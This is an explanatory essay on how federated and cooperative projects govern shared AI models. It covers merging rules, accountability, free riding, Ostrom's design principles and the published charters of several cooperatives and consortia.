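# Federated and cooperative governance of shared AI models

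## What a shared AI model is and who can decide about it

An AI model is shared when several independent parties decide how it is trained or later changed. For most widely used models, one company gathers the data, trains the model, chooses how it should answer and sells access to it. By contrast, four hospitals may train one diagnostic model together while each keeps its own patients' records. Members of a cooperative may vote on whether a developer can train on data they have pooled. A public agency may pay for a language model and publish it for anyone to use. A developer may ask a sample of citizens which principles a model should follow.

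A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Any change to them is an update. In federated learning, each participant keeps its data and sends only updates, which a coordinator merges into one model. *Federated learning*, an introduction by Shteyn, Kollnig and Inverarity (2023) for the Open Data Institute, compares this to a political federation, a union of partly self-governing states under a central government. The comparison brings out the main dispute about shared models, which is whether spreading power gives more people the standing to question those who use it or lets every office-holder blame another when something goes wrong.

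### Decisions from first data to repair

Before training starts, somebody chooses the task and decides what will count as a mistake. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 121 papers, places this step first. Next, whoever holds a set of records, whether a hospital, a cooperative or a single person, can refuse to let a model learn from it, though the others can go on without that holder. The people the model will later affect may have no say. In a hospital network, the participants are the hospitals, but the model also affects patients and doctors. Taik and colleagues criticise fairness research for considering only the participants and the server.

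The decisions during training concern the model's design, its starting weights, the number of passes over the data and when to stop. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own machines, but all of them need to start from the same weights, so someone has to choose those weights. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), the Google paper that introduced federated learning, tested this by averaging two digit-recognition models. The average performed better than either model alone when both had started from the same weights, but poorly when they had started from different random weights. In one software design, *FL-APU* (2025), the participants negotiate the training decisions and the system stores them in a "governance contract".

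The coordinator chooses who takes part in each round, applies the merging rule and sends the merged model back. Participants keep their data at home, but McMahan and colleagues wrote that the method still requires "some trust of the server". *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) describes how a coordinator could abuse that trust by looking at the training results and then altering the safety thresholds, privacy limits or admission rules. It proposes recording the rules so that any retroactive change leaves cryptographic proof. People would vote on the rules, and an operator who runs many machines would gain no extra votes.

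Setting a model's values means choosing which answers or errors to prefer. Chatbot developers may do this with a model constitution, a written list of principles used in training to shape the model's answers. For a diagnostic model, the choice can look purely technical, such as how many false alarms to accept for each tumour found. A developer can make these choices alone, put them to its members or consult the public. It can also make them without noticing, because the score it picks to test the model already favours some errors over others.

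*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) argues that releasing a model is itself an act of governance. A developer can offer answers online and keep the weights, give the weights to approved parties under contract, or publish them. A developer who publishes the weights gives up many later decisions to strangers, who can copy the weights and train derivative models that the developer never sees. Only some people can make full use of published weights, because the most advanced models also need computing power and energy, as *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out.

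When a shared model causes harm, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the model, make a corrective update and get users to install it. In federated learning, the party best placed to correct the model often cannot see the damage. Taik and colleagues note that the server typically receives no information about what happens to people downstream. A hospital sees its own patients but controls only its own part of the training. Some designs include checks during training. In *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), if no participant passes the mandatory checks in a round, the server keeps the old weights and refers the round for governance review. A faulty model already in use in a clinic also requires a party with a duty to receive complaints and the power to act on them.

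### Federated averaging and the power of the merging rule

The standard merging rule is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues designed with mobile phones in mind. Training runs in rounds. The coordinator sends the current weights to a group of participants. Each one trains on its own records, arrives at its own version of the weights and returns it. The coordinator then averages the versions, counting each participant in proportion to its share of all the records:

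merged weight = (n₁/n) × w₁ + (n₂/n) × w₂ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

Here w₁ is the first participant's value for one weight, n₁ is the number of records that participant holds, and n is the total for all K participants. The coordinator repeats the sum for every weight and starts the next round from the result.

Suppose three hospitals hold 600, 300 and 100 records, and after a round of training their values for a single model weight are 1.0, 2.0 and 6.0. Federated averaging counts each hospital in proportion to its records, which gives 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 6.0 = 1.8. If the hospitals count equally, the merged value is (1.0 + 2.0 + 6.0) / 3 = 3.0. Engineers sometimes use a median instead to limit how far one faulty participant can shift the result. The median can also count hospitals either equally or in proportion to their records.

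| Merging rule | Merged value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average by records | 1.8 | Every record counts the same |
| Average by hospital | 3.0 | Every hospital counts the same |
| Median by hospital | 2.0 | The middle one of the three values |
| Median by records | 1.0 | The largest hospital has over half the records, so the middle record is one of its own |

The hospitals, their data and their local training are the same in every row. The merged model differs because each merging rule reflects a view about whether patient records or institutions should count equally, so whoever picks the rule has power over the members. Designers of federal constitutions face the same choice between a chamber with seats by population and one with equal seats for each state.

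Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested how each hospital's share in the merging affects accuracy, using real heart-disease records from four hospitals. Setting shares by number of records instead of equally raised average accuracy from 70.9% to 74.3%, but lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 63.0%. The average is weighted by number of patients, so large hospitals count for more in both the merging and the score, and a consortium that looked only at the average would miss the drop at the worst-served hospital.

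The result was starker for skin images from six centres. One centre held 53.4% of the training images, so under a median by records the merged model was that centre's model, as in the last row of the table. Malkani calls this a dictatorship. The second-largest centre got 43.1% accuracy on its own patients, against 74.3% under federated averaging. The five smaller centres would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving. In the heart-disease network, however, a hospital that left could lose up to 34.4 points on its own patients, which gives a dissatisfied member little bargaining power. Malkani used small models and networks of four and six institutions, so the percentages may not carry over to large language models. But in any project that takes a median by records, a member with more than half the records determines the merged model.

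Counting records, the usual rule, does not always produce the most accurate model, although higher average accuracy is the obvious argument for it. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) reports that on an image collection called Pets, equal shares raised accuracy by 1.37 percentage points over shares by size. *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) warns that counting records may bias a model towards the hospitals with the most data. Even where counting records gives the highest average accuracy, the members of a consortium still have to decide whose accuracy matters.

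Some designers leave this question out of governance. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) describes a system in which governance determines who may take part and the algorithm determines how to combine their contributions. Malkani's figures are evidence against such a clean division, because the method of combining can raise accuracy for one hospital's patients and lower it for another's. A more elaborate formula doesn't remove the politics either. *Governance-Aware Federated Learning* combines the number of records with a trust score, so influence depends partly on whoever sets the terms of that score.

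### Four forms of shared control

A data cooperative is a member-owned organisation that pools its members' data and decides on its use by member vote. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) adds that members join voluntarily, keep ownership of their own data and typically have one vote each. If such a cooperative weighted members' model updates by number of records, members with more data would have more influence on the model despite having equal votes. A cooperative usually exercises its control over the data. Garrido-Merchán observes that data cooperatives tend to lack the computing power to use the data they pool. If an outside partner trains the model, the members' say over every later step depends on their contract with that partner.

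In a federated learning consortium, independent organisations such as hospitals or banks agree to train a model together without exchanging their data. Members control their own records and their part of the training, but control over how the results are merged into the shared model varies. Garrido-Merchán separates consortia whose members set the training goal and the merging rule from those whose members only opt in to a coordinator's choices. Shteyn and colleagues advise organisations to agree on roles at the start and to consider who controls the central server. In *PoCoFL* (2026), members agree on policies for both local training and merging, and an auditor such as a supervisory authority can check compliance without access to the data or the model.

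Federated learning alone does not make a model shared. Google used it to train models for its phone keyboard with updates from a very large number of devices, but Google decides the training goal and the rule for merging updates, and the phones' owners have no vote on either.

A public-interest model project builds a model with public or charitable money and releases it for general use. Its staff and funders usually control training, values and release, but they lose much of that control once the weights are public. Advocates often define the category more strictly. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, uses "public AI" for systems that are accountable to the public, have openly accessible components and serve a clear public purpose. This definition excludes unaccountable projects, so it cannot be used to test whether public funding brings accountability. *The Annual AI Governance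 Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, uses a looser definition, in which public institutions develop or support the system and it serves social goals rather than private profit alone.

A platform cooperative is a member-owned organisation that runs a digital service, here one that includes AI models. Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *What Is a Platform Co-op?* describes businesses that sell mainly through a website, app or protocol and that workers and users own and govern democratically. The International Cooperative Alliance also defines cooperatives in general by joint ownership and democratic control, and it kept both in the June 2026 draft of its *Revised Statement on the Cooperative Identity* (2026). Members of a platform cooperative mainly control how a model is used. They decide which model the service runs, for whom, and when to switch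 it off. If an outside company trained the model, members took no part in the earlier steps.

Few projects cover every step. Garrido-Merchán argues that a community that controls only one layer can lose its gains at the next. For example, members may govern their data well, but a private firm may then restrict access to the model built from it. The argument builds on design principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom drew from shared fisheries and irrigation systems.

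### Accountability and safety responsibility

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the use of "accountable" in political speech, where it can mean little more than "well run", and an observer can check whether it is met. In a consortium, the actor might be the coordinator, and the forum a board of member hospitals with the power to replace it. The consequences can be informal, such as public embarrassment, but for Bovens an actor that faces no possible consequences is only supplying information, not giving an account.

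Much of what shared projects offer falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense. Publishing a model's training data is transparency, which helps a forum hold the developer to account but does not create one. Asking citizens to choose a model's principles is participation, which comes before the developer acts, whereas accountability examines what the developer has already done. Control is broader than accountability, since orders and money can direct people's conduct without anyone having to explain anything.

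Federated consortia are especially weak at imposing consequences. Garrido-Merchán notes that members can punish a misbehaving participant only by excluding it, which could also hurt the members that remain. In Malkani's data on the heart-disease network, when either of the two largest hospitals dropped out, accuracy for the rest fell by only about 2 points under federated averaging, but by 15 to 19 points under several merging rules that ignore size. A threat to expel the biggest member is hard to believe when the others would lose that much accuracy.

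Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell whom to question. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each person for their own contribution. All four strategies are hard to apply to shared models. A consortium may exist only as a contract, with no legal body that can answer for it, and independent hospitals have no common head. Making any member answer for everything would hold the hospital with 100 records as responsible as the one with 600. Judging each member by its contribution requires someone to know the contributions, and some projects use secure aggregation, a technique that hides individual updates even from the coordinator.

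Safety responsibility is a named party's duty to prevent, detect and repair harm from a model. A project can have accountability without it. For example, a cooperative's board might report to the members every year, answer their questions and risk losing its seats, while nobody has the job of testing the model before release or receiving reports of harm. The members could punish the board after an injury, but no one would have had the task of preventing it. A project can also have safety responsibility without accountability. A consortium might appoint a safety officer who tests each merged model and can halt its release, but who reports to no one and whom the members cannot remove. The model may be quite safe, but nobody can demand an explanation when the officer makes a mistake.

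Agreements can settle some questions of responsibility for a shared model. *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) recommends a data-sharing agreement across the whole consortium, which can allocate responsibility for privacy breaches. It adds that federated learning, as a technical solution, doesn't change the parties' fundamental legal rights and responsibilities. However, a clause about privacy breaches doesn't give anyone the duty to catch other harms, such as a wrong diagnosis.

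### Two rival claims and the evidence for them

Advocates claim that spreading control over a model's values and updates makes its makers more accountable. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* (2024) calls for ultimate control over development to rest with the public. Advocates reason that members who hold data, votes or funds can insist on explanations and withdraw their support if the answers are poor. A single company's users can usually only stop using the product.

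The opposing argument is that spreading control leaves nobody responsible for safety. Each party governs one step, but harm can arise from how the steps combine. A hospital can blame the merging rule, the coordinator can blame the hospital's data, and both can blame whoever altered the model after release. On this view, it is easier to hold one company to its duties than a dozen partners.

Both claims can be true of the same project. For example, a consortium may be fully accountable to its member hospitals but not to any of their patients. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the people who can ask questions include those at risk, whether they can impose consequences that matter to the model's makers, and whether a named party with the technical means to act has accepted the duty to prevent and repair harm.

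Theories of collective control predict when groups will look after a shared resource, but they are based mostly on settings where nobody could copy the resource for free. Charters, contracts and laws set out who has which duties, but not whether anyone performs them. Case histories record what people did, including when things went wrong, but there are few of them, and they rarely come with a comparable project under single control. In early 2023, Shteyn and colleagues still found relatively few complete implementations of federated learning.

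Experiments can isolate one cause, as Malkani did by changing the merging rule while keeping the hospitals the same. But experiments often use artificial settings. Taik and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the papers they reviewed tested fairness methods on data from the field in question. Observing released models can show whether safeguards still work once outsiders have the weights. To link a failure to how a project was governed, an observer also needs to know who could have prevented it and what they did.

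## What theories of collective control predict

Suppose ten hospitals share a model with a hidden defect that has an expected cost of 10, or 1 for each hospital. A single check costing 3 would find the defect in time. The check is worthwhile for the group, which would spend 3 to save 10. But the hospital that runs it pays the whole 3 and saves only 1, so it ends up 2 worse off than if nobody had checked. If every hospital reasons this way, nobody checks, and together they lose 10.

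Economists call this free riding. With ten equal members and a check that costs 3, it can occur when the expected loss is between 3 and 30. Below 3, the check isn't worth running. Above 30, each hospital's share of the loss exceeds 3, so any of them would gain by checking alone. A member with a large enough stake may also run the check for its own benefit. If the largest centre in Malkani's skin-image network bore 53.4% of a loss of 10, in line with its share of the images, it would save 5.3 by spending 3. Its size, which let it dictate the merged model under one merging rule, would therefore also give it a reason to check the model.

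The example assumes that the hospitals bear the whole loss. If patients bear 8 of the 10 and the hospitals only 2, the check costs the hospitals more than it saves them, so even a consortium that cooperates perfectly has no financial reason to run it. Most theories of collective control explain how members come to act in their group's interest, but explain less about how the group comes to act in the interest of outsiders such as the patients.

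### Why a team may need an outsider

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed free riding among people who produce something together. As Border (2004) explains in *Moral hazard in teams*, the members can observe the team's total output but not how hard each of the others worked. A member who slacks keeps all the effort saved, while the whole team shares the loss. For everyone to work as hard as the group would like, each member has to gain 1 whenever the group gains 1. If sᵢ is member i's share of each extra unit, full incentives require

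s₁ = s₂ = … = sₙ = 1

but a team that shares out exactly what it earns needs

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1

With two or more members, these conditions contradict each other.

Holmstrom's solution is an outsider who can withhold part of what the team earns. Suppose each of the ten hospitals leaves a deposit of 5 with an outside body, which keeps all the deposits if the defect does harm. A hospital that expects nobody else to check now saves 6 by spending 3 on a check. The outside body has to keep the money, because dividing it equally among the hospitals would give each its 5 back. Holmstrom concluded that firms which partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships that distribute their output among the partners. For a shared model, a funder or an insurer could act as the outsider, but a consortium that answers only to its own members has nobody in that role.

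Even with deposits, each hospital would prefer another to do the checking, so someone still has to assign the job. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) examines when declaring a single person responsible solves a free-rider problem. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) finds that a team whose members dislike risk can sometimes manage without an outsider by using a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the result is poor, though hospital boards seem unlikely to sign one.

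### Ostrom's principles applied to a shared model

Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had solved such problems for themselves. She first looked for specific rules that made shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems succeed, but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. Her team found 27 kinds of rule just for deciding who could use a resource. *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (Ostrom, 2010) instead lists eight broader "design principles" that long-lived systems tended to share and failed ones lacked. The table applies them to a hospital consortium.

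| Ostrom's principle | What it could mean for a shared model |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | The agreement names the members and states whether they share data, weights or both |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Hospitals that gain most from the model contribute most data, money or testing |
| Most people affected can take part in changing the rules | Members vote on the training goal and the merging rule, and patients have a say too |
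| Users, or people accountable to them, monitor both conduct and the resource | Members or their auditor check updates and test the merged model at every hospital |
| Penalties start very low and rise with repeated violations | A member that sends faulty updates gets a warning, then less weight in the merging, then a suspension |
| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | A small panel decides within days whether an update lowered one hospital's accuracy |
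| Government recognises the users' right to make rules | The law lets hospitals form a consortium and govern it themselves |
| Several layers of governance for connected systems | Each hospital governs its records, the consortium governs the merged model, and a national body handles problems that cross consortia |

The principles have substantial support in their original setting. Ostrom cites a review of over 100 studies, two-thirds of which confirmed that robust systems have most of these features and failed ones don't. In her laboratory experiments, eight people chose how much to take from a common resource. Left alone, they overused it even more than standard theory predicted. When individuals could pay to fine each other, gross earnings rose, but they spent so much on fines that net earnings fell. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of penalties did best, reaching 90%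 of the best possible outcome after deducting fines.

Some of this evidence counts against relying on an outside authority, at least a weak one. In a field experiment in Colombia, villagers who faced an imposed limit on forest use, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round, took more than villagers who had no imposed rule but could talk to each other. Among 163 real forests, those that governments had designated as protected were no denser than the rest, whereas a study of 178 groups of forest users found a strong link between monitoring and forest density. A consortium's charter may likewise matter less than whether anyone regularly checks the model.

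This evidence is hard to apply to AI because copying a model's weights leaves no less for anyone else, whereas catching a fish leaves fewer for other boats. Garrido-Merchán argues that upkeep is still scarce. Someone has to document the data, host the files and replace old tests, which lose their value once developers have trained models on the questions. On this view, a shared model is more likely to suffer from neglect than from overuse, so Ostrom's experiments on overuse are only indirect evidence about whether members would do enough testing.

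A deeper problem is that Ostrom's principles explain how a resource survives for its users, but a shared model also affects people who don't use it. Fishers who ruin a fishery lose their own living, but when hospitals neglect a model, much of the harm may fall on patients. A consortium could satisfy nearly all eight principles and last for decades while its model misdiagnosed a group of patients whose results no member checked. The third principle, that most people affected by the rules should help make them, offers some protection if the consortium counts patients among those affected.

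Garrido-Merchán pairs each of the eight principles with five resources: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. He rates on a four-point scale how well institutions have developed each of the 40 combinations. Data rates highest, because trusts, cooperatives and Indigenous communities' rules over their own data cover several of the principles. Monitoring is strong for computing power and models. Energy is among the weakest areas, since AI projects have barely begun to govern their own consumption. Graduated penalties are also weak for every resource. Public computing programmes monitor well, but administrators, not users, decide who gets access.

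These ratings are one author's judgement, which he calls "a map, not a measurement". They aren't evidence that projects with higher ratings last longer or do less harm. He rates federated consortia as strong on monitoring because outsiders and members can audit who participates and what they contribute. They can audit who took part in a round, but secure aggregation hides what each participant sent.

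### Owners who want different things

Even members who are willing to work for the group may disagree about what it should do. In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) describes two drawbacks of making decisions together. Owners spend time informing themselves, arguing and building coalitions, and they may reach a poor decision, for example because the best-informed owners or those who control the agenda get their way. Both drawbacks tend to get worse as the owners' interests diverge.

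Hansmann's evidence comes from the kinds of firms that exist. Partnerships of two or three people often combine different interests, such as one partner who provides the money and another who runs the business. In firms with more owners, the owners' interests are overwhelmingly alike. Farmers' marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, although selling several would spread their risks. Some leading law firms used to divide profits strictly by age, apparently because any attempt to reward performance would have caused a dispute. Hansmann admits that he has no systematic data on how quickly mixed ownership becomes rarer as the number of owners grows, and that it's unclear whether firms lose more from the decision process or from the resulting decisions.

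By this standard, a consortium of similar hospitals looks easier to govern than a project that gives votes to hospitals, patients, a ministry and a software company. But even similar hospitals can disagree, since a merging rule that helps one may harm another. If collective decisions become too difficult, members may leave them to the coordinator and share control only in name. Fink (2024), in *Data cooperative*, cites a warning from earlier research that many cooperatives turn into ordinary hierarchies unless they teach their members how to govern.

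Franchises show why co-owners find it hard to punish each other. Hardware and grocery store owners often jointly own their franchisor, but fast-food restaurant owners rarely do. Hansmann suggests this is probably because one bad restaurant damages the whole brand, so the franchisor must be ready to expel it, which is difficult for co-owners who expect equal treatment. The groups Ostrom studied did penalize members, but their penalties started very low. Both findings can hold if members accept small, agreed penalties from one another but are reluctant to expel each other. A federated consortium could apply such a penalty by temporarily reducing a member's weight in the merging, provided the others can detect a faulty update.

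Hansmann's theory also contains one of the better arguments for shared control. Early in the twentieth century, American farmers couldn't judge the quality of commercial fertiliser or hybrid seed, and investor-owned producers took advantage of them. Farmers set up supply cooperatives in response, which had no reason to cheat their own members. Investor-owned firms regained the market only when quality became easier to verify, partly because of federal disclosure rules. Users of AI models are often in the farmers' position, because they can't tell from a few good answers how a model will behave in unusual cases. A cooperative removes the motive to exploit their ignorance but not the ignorance itself, so its managers may still release an unsafe model in good faith.

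Owners who deal with an organisation every day should also be good at spotting bad management. Hansmann infers that this ability doesn't decide who owns a firm, because employees are well placed to monitor large firms but rarely own them.

### Many hands in one model

When several members fail to check a model, an outsider has to work out whom to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in his 1980 work on public officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996 and listed three other barriers to accountability: developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and owners avoid liability for what they own. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisit her argument for machine learning.

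Later work studies the problem in supply chains rather than single organisations, with different firms providing the data, the model and the final product. *No One to Blame* distinguishes the two settings, and a consortium can have the problem in both. For example, responsibility may be unclear between the doctors, data team and managers within a hospital, and no one may have authority over the whole when several hospitals work together. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes how participants accept responsibility only for the components they control and may ignore harm elsewhere. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

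Sometimes no single part of a system is at fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, computer-related disasters seldom result from one error. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses an AI system may not know about a risk: suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may be unaware of the risk themselves, or the risk may arise only when their technologies interact. McMahan and colleagues found a simple case of interaction when they averaged two models with different starting weights and got a poor result, since the fault lay in the combination and not in either model.

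*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. In a consortium, different members may meet different criteria. A hospital knows its own patients, the coordinator controls the merging, and a third member may have the best testing staff. Legal rules on joint responsibility can settle who pays for an injury, but the members still have to decide beforehand who will run which test.

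The supply-chain literature also weakens the case for single control. A company that trains its own model may buy data from one firm, rent computers from another and sell the model to a third, so several firms are involved in its products too. The company does have the advantage of a management and a legal identity that outsiders can hold accountable. A consortium could gain both by setting up a legal body with its own director, but its members would give up some independence.

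### One weak member and ten reviewers

Adding members increases the chance that a model receives a defective update. If each of ten members independently has a 2% chance of contributing one, the chance of at least one defective update is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Prevention also depends heavily on the weakest member. If one member has a 20% chance of sending a defective update, the group's chance can't fall below 20%, however careful the other nine are.

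More members can make defects easier to detect. If ten members independently review the merged model and each has a 30% chance of spotting a given defect, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But that figure assumes all ten review the model, and each has a reason to leave the work to the others, as in the free-rider example. The table combines the two calculations for ten contributors, each with a 2% chance of introducing a defect.

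| Members who review | Chance of catching a given defect | Chance that at least one defect gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 18% |
| 1 | 30% | 13% |
| 3 | 66% | 7% |
| 5 | 83% | 3% |
| 8 | 94% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.6% |

A single organisation with one 2% source of defects and one reviewer would let a defect through 1.4% of the time. On these numbers, at least eight of the ten members have to review the shared model before it becomes safer than that. A single organisation could also hire ten reviewers, but a consortium's reviewers would have different patients, equipment and employers, which makes it more likely that one will see what another has missed.

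All these figures assume independence, which can fail in several ways:

- Members may share a source of defects, such as faulty training software. In the extreme case, the chance of any defect falls from 18% to 2%, but all ten updates are then defective together, and a merging rule that ignores outliers can't help.
- Reviewers may use the same test questions and miss the same things. If their results match perfectly, ten reviewers catch 30%, no more than one would.
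- A defect may appear only in one hospital's patients, in which case the other nine reviewers add nothing.
- Each reviewer may take less care because nine others are looking. If the individual chance of spotting a defect drops to 10%, all ten together catch 65%.
- An attacker can choose the most careless member deliberately, so an average chance of 2% no longer describes the risk.

Finding a defect also helps only if the finder can stop the release. Suppose a halt requires six votes out of ten, and members vote for it only if they have found the defect themselves. The chance of a halt is then about 5%, compared with 97% if any one reviewer can stop the release. But ten independent reviewers with vetoes would also block about 40% of sound updates if each wrongly objected to 5% of them. A consortium could let any member pause a release briefly and have an expert panel decide what happens next.

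### Combining members' values

Voting on a model's values raises a different difficulty, because there may be no defect to find and members may simply want different answers. Social choice theory studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat an AI system as such a procedure:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

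X is a user's request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the system's answer. In the example given, a chatbot helps school students find university courses. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents want information on scholarships, and each university wants its own interests to feature prominently.

Social choice theorists judge a procedure by properties that it ought to have. Bachmann and colleagues adapt several of these to AI:

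- Anonymity requires equal treatment of all stakeholders. A system that ignores everybody satisfies it, so it can't show that people have influence.
- Participation requires that nobody gets a worse answer, by their own standards, because they stated their preferences.
- Unanimity rules out an answer if everyone strictly prefers another one that the system could have given.
- Pareto efficiency extends this to cases where some people are indifferent and at least one prefers the other answer. It isn't a test of fairness, since an answer that is ideal for one stakeholder and terrible for the rest can pass.
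- Proportionality requires that a group with, say, 20% of the stakeholders can influence at least 20% of the decisions.

Language models are too complex and variable for anyone to guarantee these properties, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often a system violates them over many requests. One test compares the system's answer with the answer it gives when it ignores the stakeholders. If every stakeholder prefers the second answer, consulting them has made things worse. Bachmann and colleagues have not run such tests, and say researchers would first need suitable benchmarks.

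Writing a model constitution corresponds to multi-winner voting, in which voters choose several candidates at once. Suppose 100 members are choosing ten principles. Sixty approve one set of ten, and the other forty approve a different ten. If the principles with the most approvals win, the majority gets all ten. A proportional rule would give the majority six and the minority four. The mixed list is fairer to the minority, but its principles may conflict, and then someone must decide which one applies to a given request. Developers have already consulted the public on constitutions, but Bachmann and colleagues note that one such process, collective constitutional AI, has no formal guarantees.

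For numerical choices, Bachmann and colleagues suggest taking the median to limit the effect of extreme or strategic votes. Suppose five hospitals propose 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20% as the highest acceptable rate of missed tumours. The median is 3%, and the last hospital can't raise it by asking for 90% instead. However, Hansmann notes that majority voting tends to pick the median, and lists this as a possible drawback. The hospital that asked for 1% may have patients at unusually high risk, but the median doesn't reflect how much more is at stake for them.

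Social choice theory can show the trade-offs in a voting rule, but only after someone has decided who votes. Bachmann and colleagues leave open who the stakeholders are and how much weight each should have, and their framework does not cover monitoring or maintenance after release. A project could therefore combine its members' values well and still have no one responsible for repairing the model.

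### Predictions to test

The theories disagree less than they first appear to, because they describe different conditions. Together they support several predictions about shared models, each of which evidence could contradict:

1. Shared control will last longest among members with similar interests. Mixed groups will stay small, adopt simple equal-treatment rules or leave decisions to the coordinator. Long-lived projects in which many dissimilar members regularly settle contested questions by vote would count against this.
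2. Members with small stakes will rarely test the merged model unless someone pays them or gives them the job by name. Regular, thorough and unpaid testing by small members would contradict this.
3. Consortia will use small penalties that members agreed in advance, but almost never expel anyone. Frequent expulsions would suggest that Hansmann's franchise example doesn't carry over.
4. Projects will repair harm to their members faster than harm to outsiders. Records showing equally quick repairs for patients or other people without a vote would be evidence against this.
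5. More contributors will bring in more defects, and more reviewers will catch more of them only if they have different data or methods and one of them can halt a release. If ten reviewers using the same tests did as well as ten using different ones, independence would matter less than the arithmetic implies.
6. Member-owned projects will have the greatest advantage where users can't judge a model's quality, and will lose some of it once disclosure rules or outside tests make quality visible.
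7. Public input that has real influence will change a model's answers in ways the participants prefer. If people can't tell the resulting model from one trained without their input, or like it less, the consultation has given them little control.
8. Publishing a model's weights will weaken collective control, because the original members can't penalise outsiders who remove its safeguards. Derivative models that keep their safeguards without any enforcement would count against this.

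## What the charters and contracts say

If the theories are right, a shared project should decide in advance who tests the model, who can halt a release and what happens to a member that breaks the rules. Founders usually settle these questions in a charter or contract. Two cooperatives, a research collaboration and a new training consortium have published theirs, so their answers can be compared.

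The *Statutes of the READ COOP SCE* (2022) govern a cooperative in Innsbruck that runs Transkribus, a platform for recognising and searching text in historical documents. MIDATA's statutes (2019) govern a non-profit cooperative in Zurich whose platform lets people store personal data, especially health data, and share it for research. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, released its BLOOM language models under a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which bans certain uses. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry in 2026 so that institutions in different countries could train one base model without moving their data.

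A cooperative's statutes bind its members and officers, while a licence binds the people who use a finished model. Tapestry's public pages mostly describe plans for rules that its work groups have not yet written. In the table, "no rule" means only that the statutes or the licence contain none; the organisation may have one in its terms of use or internal regulations.

| Question | READ-COOP statutes | MIDATA statutes | BigScience licence | Project Tapestry |
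|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | People and organisations that can use the service, plus investors, if the board approves (Art. 9) | People living in Switzerland, if the board approves (Art. 9) | No rule on membership; anyone may use the model on the licence's terms (paras. 2 and 4) | Open call to researchers, computing providers, governments and universities |
| How are votes counted? | One per person, one to five per organisation; investors get at most 25% of all votes (Art. 20) | One per member (Art. 19) | No rule | A work group is to settle "decision rights" |
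| Who approves an update or release? | No specific rule; the board runs the business (Art. 15) | No specific rule; an ethics council reviews services and research projects (Art. 31) | BigScience may "update the Model through electronic means" (para. 7); no approval procedure | One work group handles merging, another "release gates" |
| Who may change the model's values? | No rule; members set "principles of business policy" (Art. 24) | No rule; the ethics council advises and the board decides (Arts. 24 and 31) | 13 use restrictions (Attachment A); no rule on who may amend them | Each participant for its own derivative model; partly open for the base model |
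| What happens to a leaver's data and influence? | Refund of shares (Art. 10); no rule on data or influence | Right to delete data from the platform (Art. 4); no rule on influence | Contributors' copyright grants are "perpetual" and "irrevocable" (para. 2) | "Right to exit"; participants keep their data and derivative models |
| Who must act when harm appears? | No specific rule | No specific rule | Users "assume any risks" (para. 9); no duty for BigScience | Work groups for safety testing and security; none lists incident response |

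MIDATA has detailed rules on data and membership but thin ones on values, updates and incidents. READ-COOP's statutes fix the price of a vote but contain nothing about the documents members upload or any model trained on them. BigScience's licence has a long list of values and no rules on membership. Neither cooperative's statutes nor the licence makes a named party responsible for investigating and repairing a harmful model, and Tapestry's division of work among eight groups doesn't include that job either.

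Cooperative law probably explains much of this. READ-COOP drew up its statutes under a 2003 EU regulation and an 1873 Austrian act, and MIDATA under the Swiss Code of Obligations. Lawyers had long experience writing clauses on shares, meetings and audits, but few precedents for one on changing a model's weights. The founders also wrote the statutes early, adopting them five days apart in the summer of 2019, and READ-COOP's 2022 version only corrects the name of a founding member.

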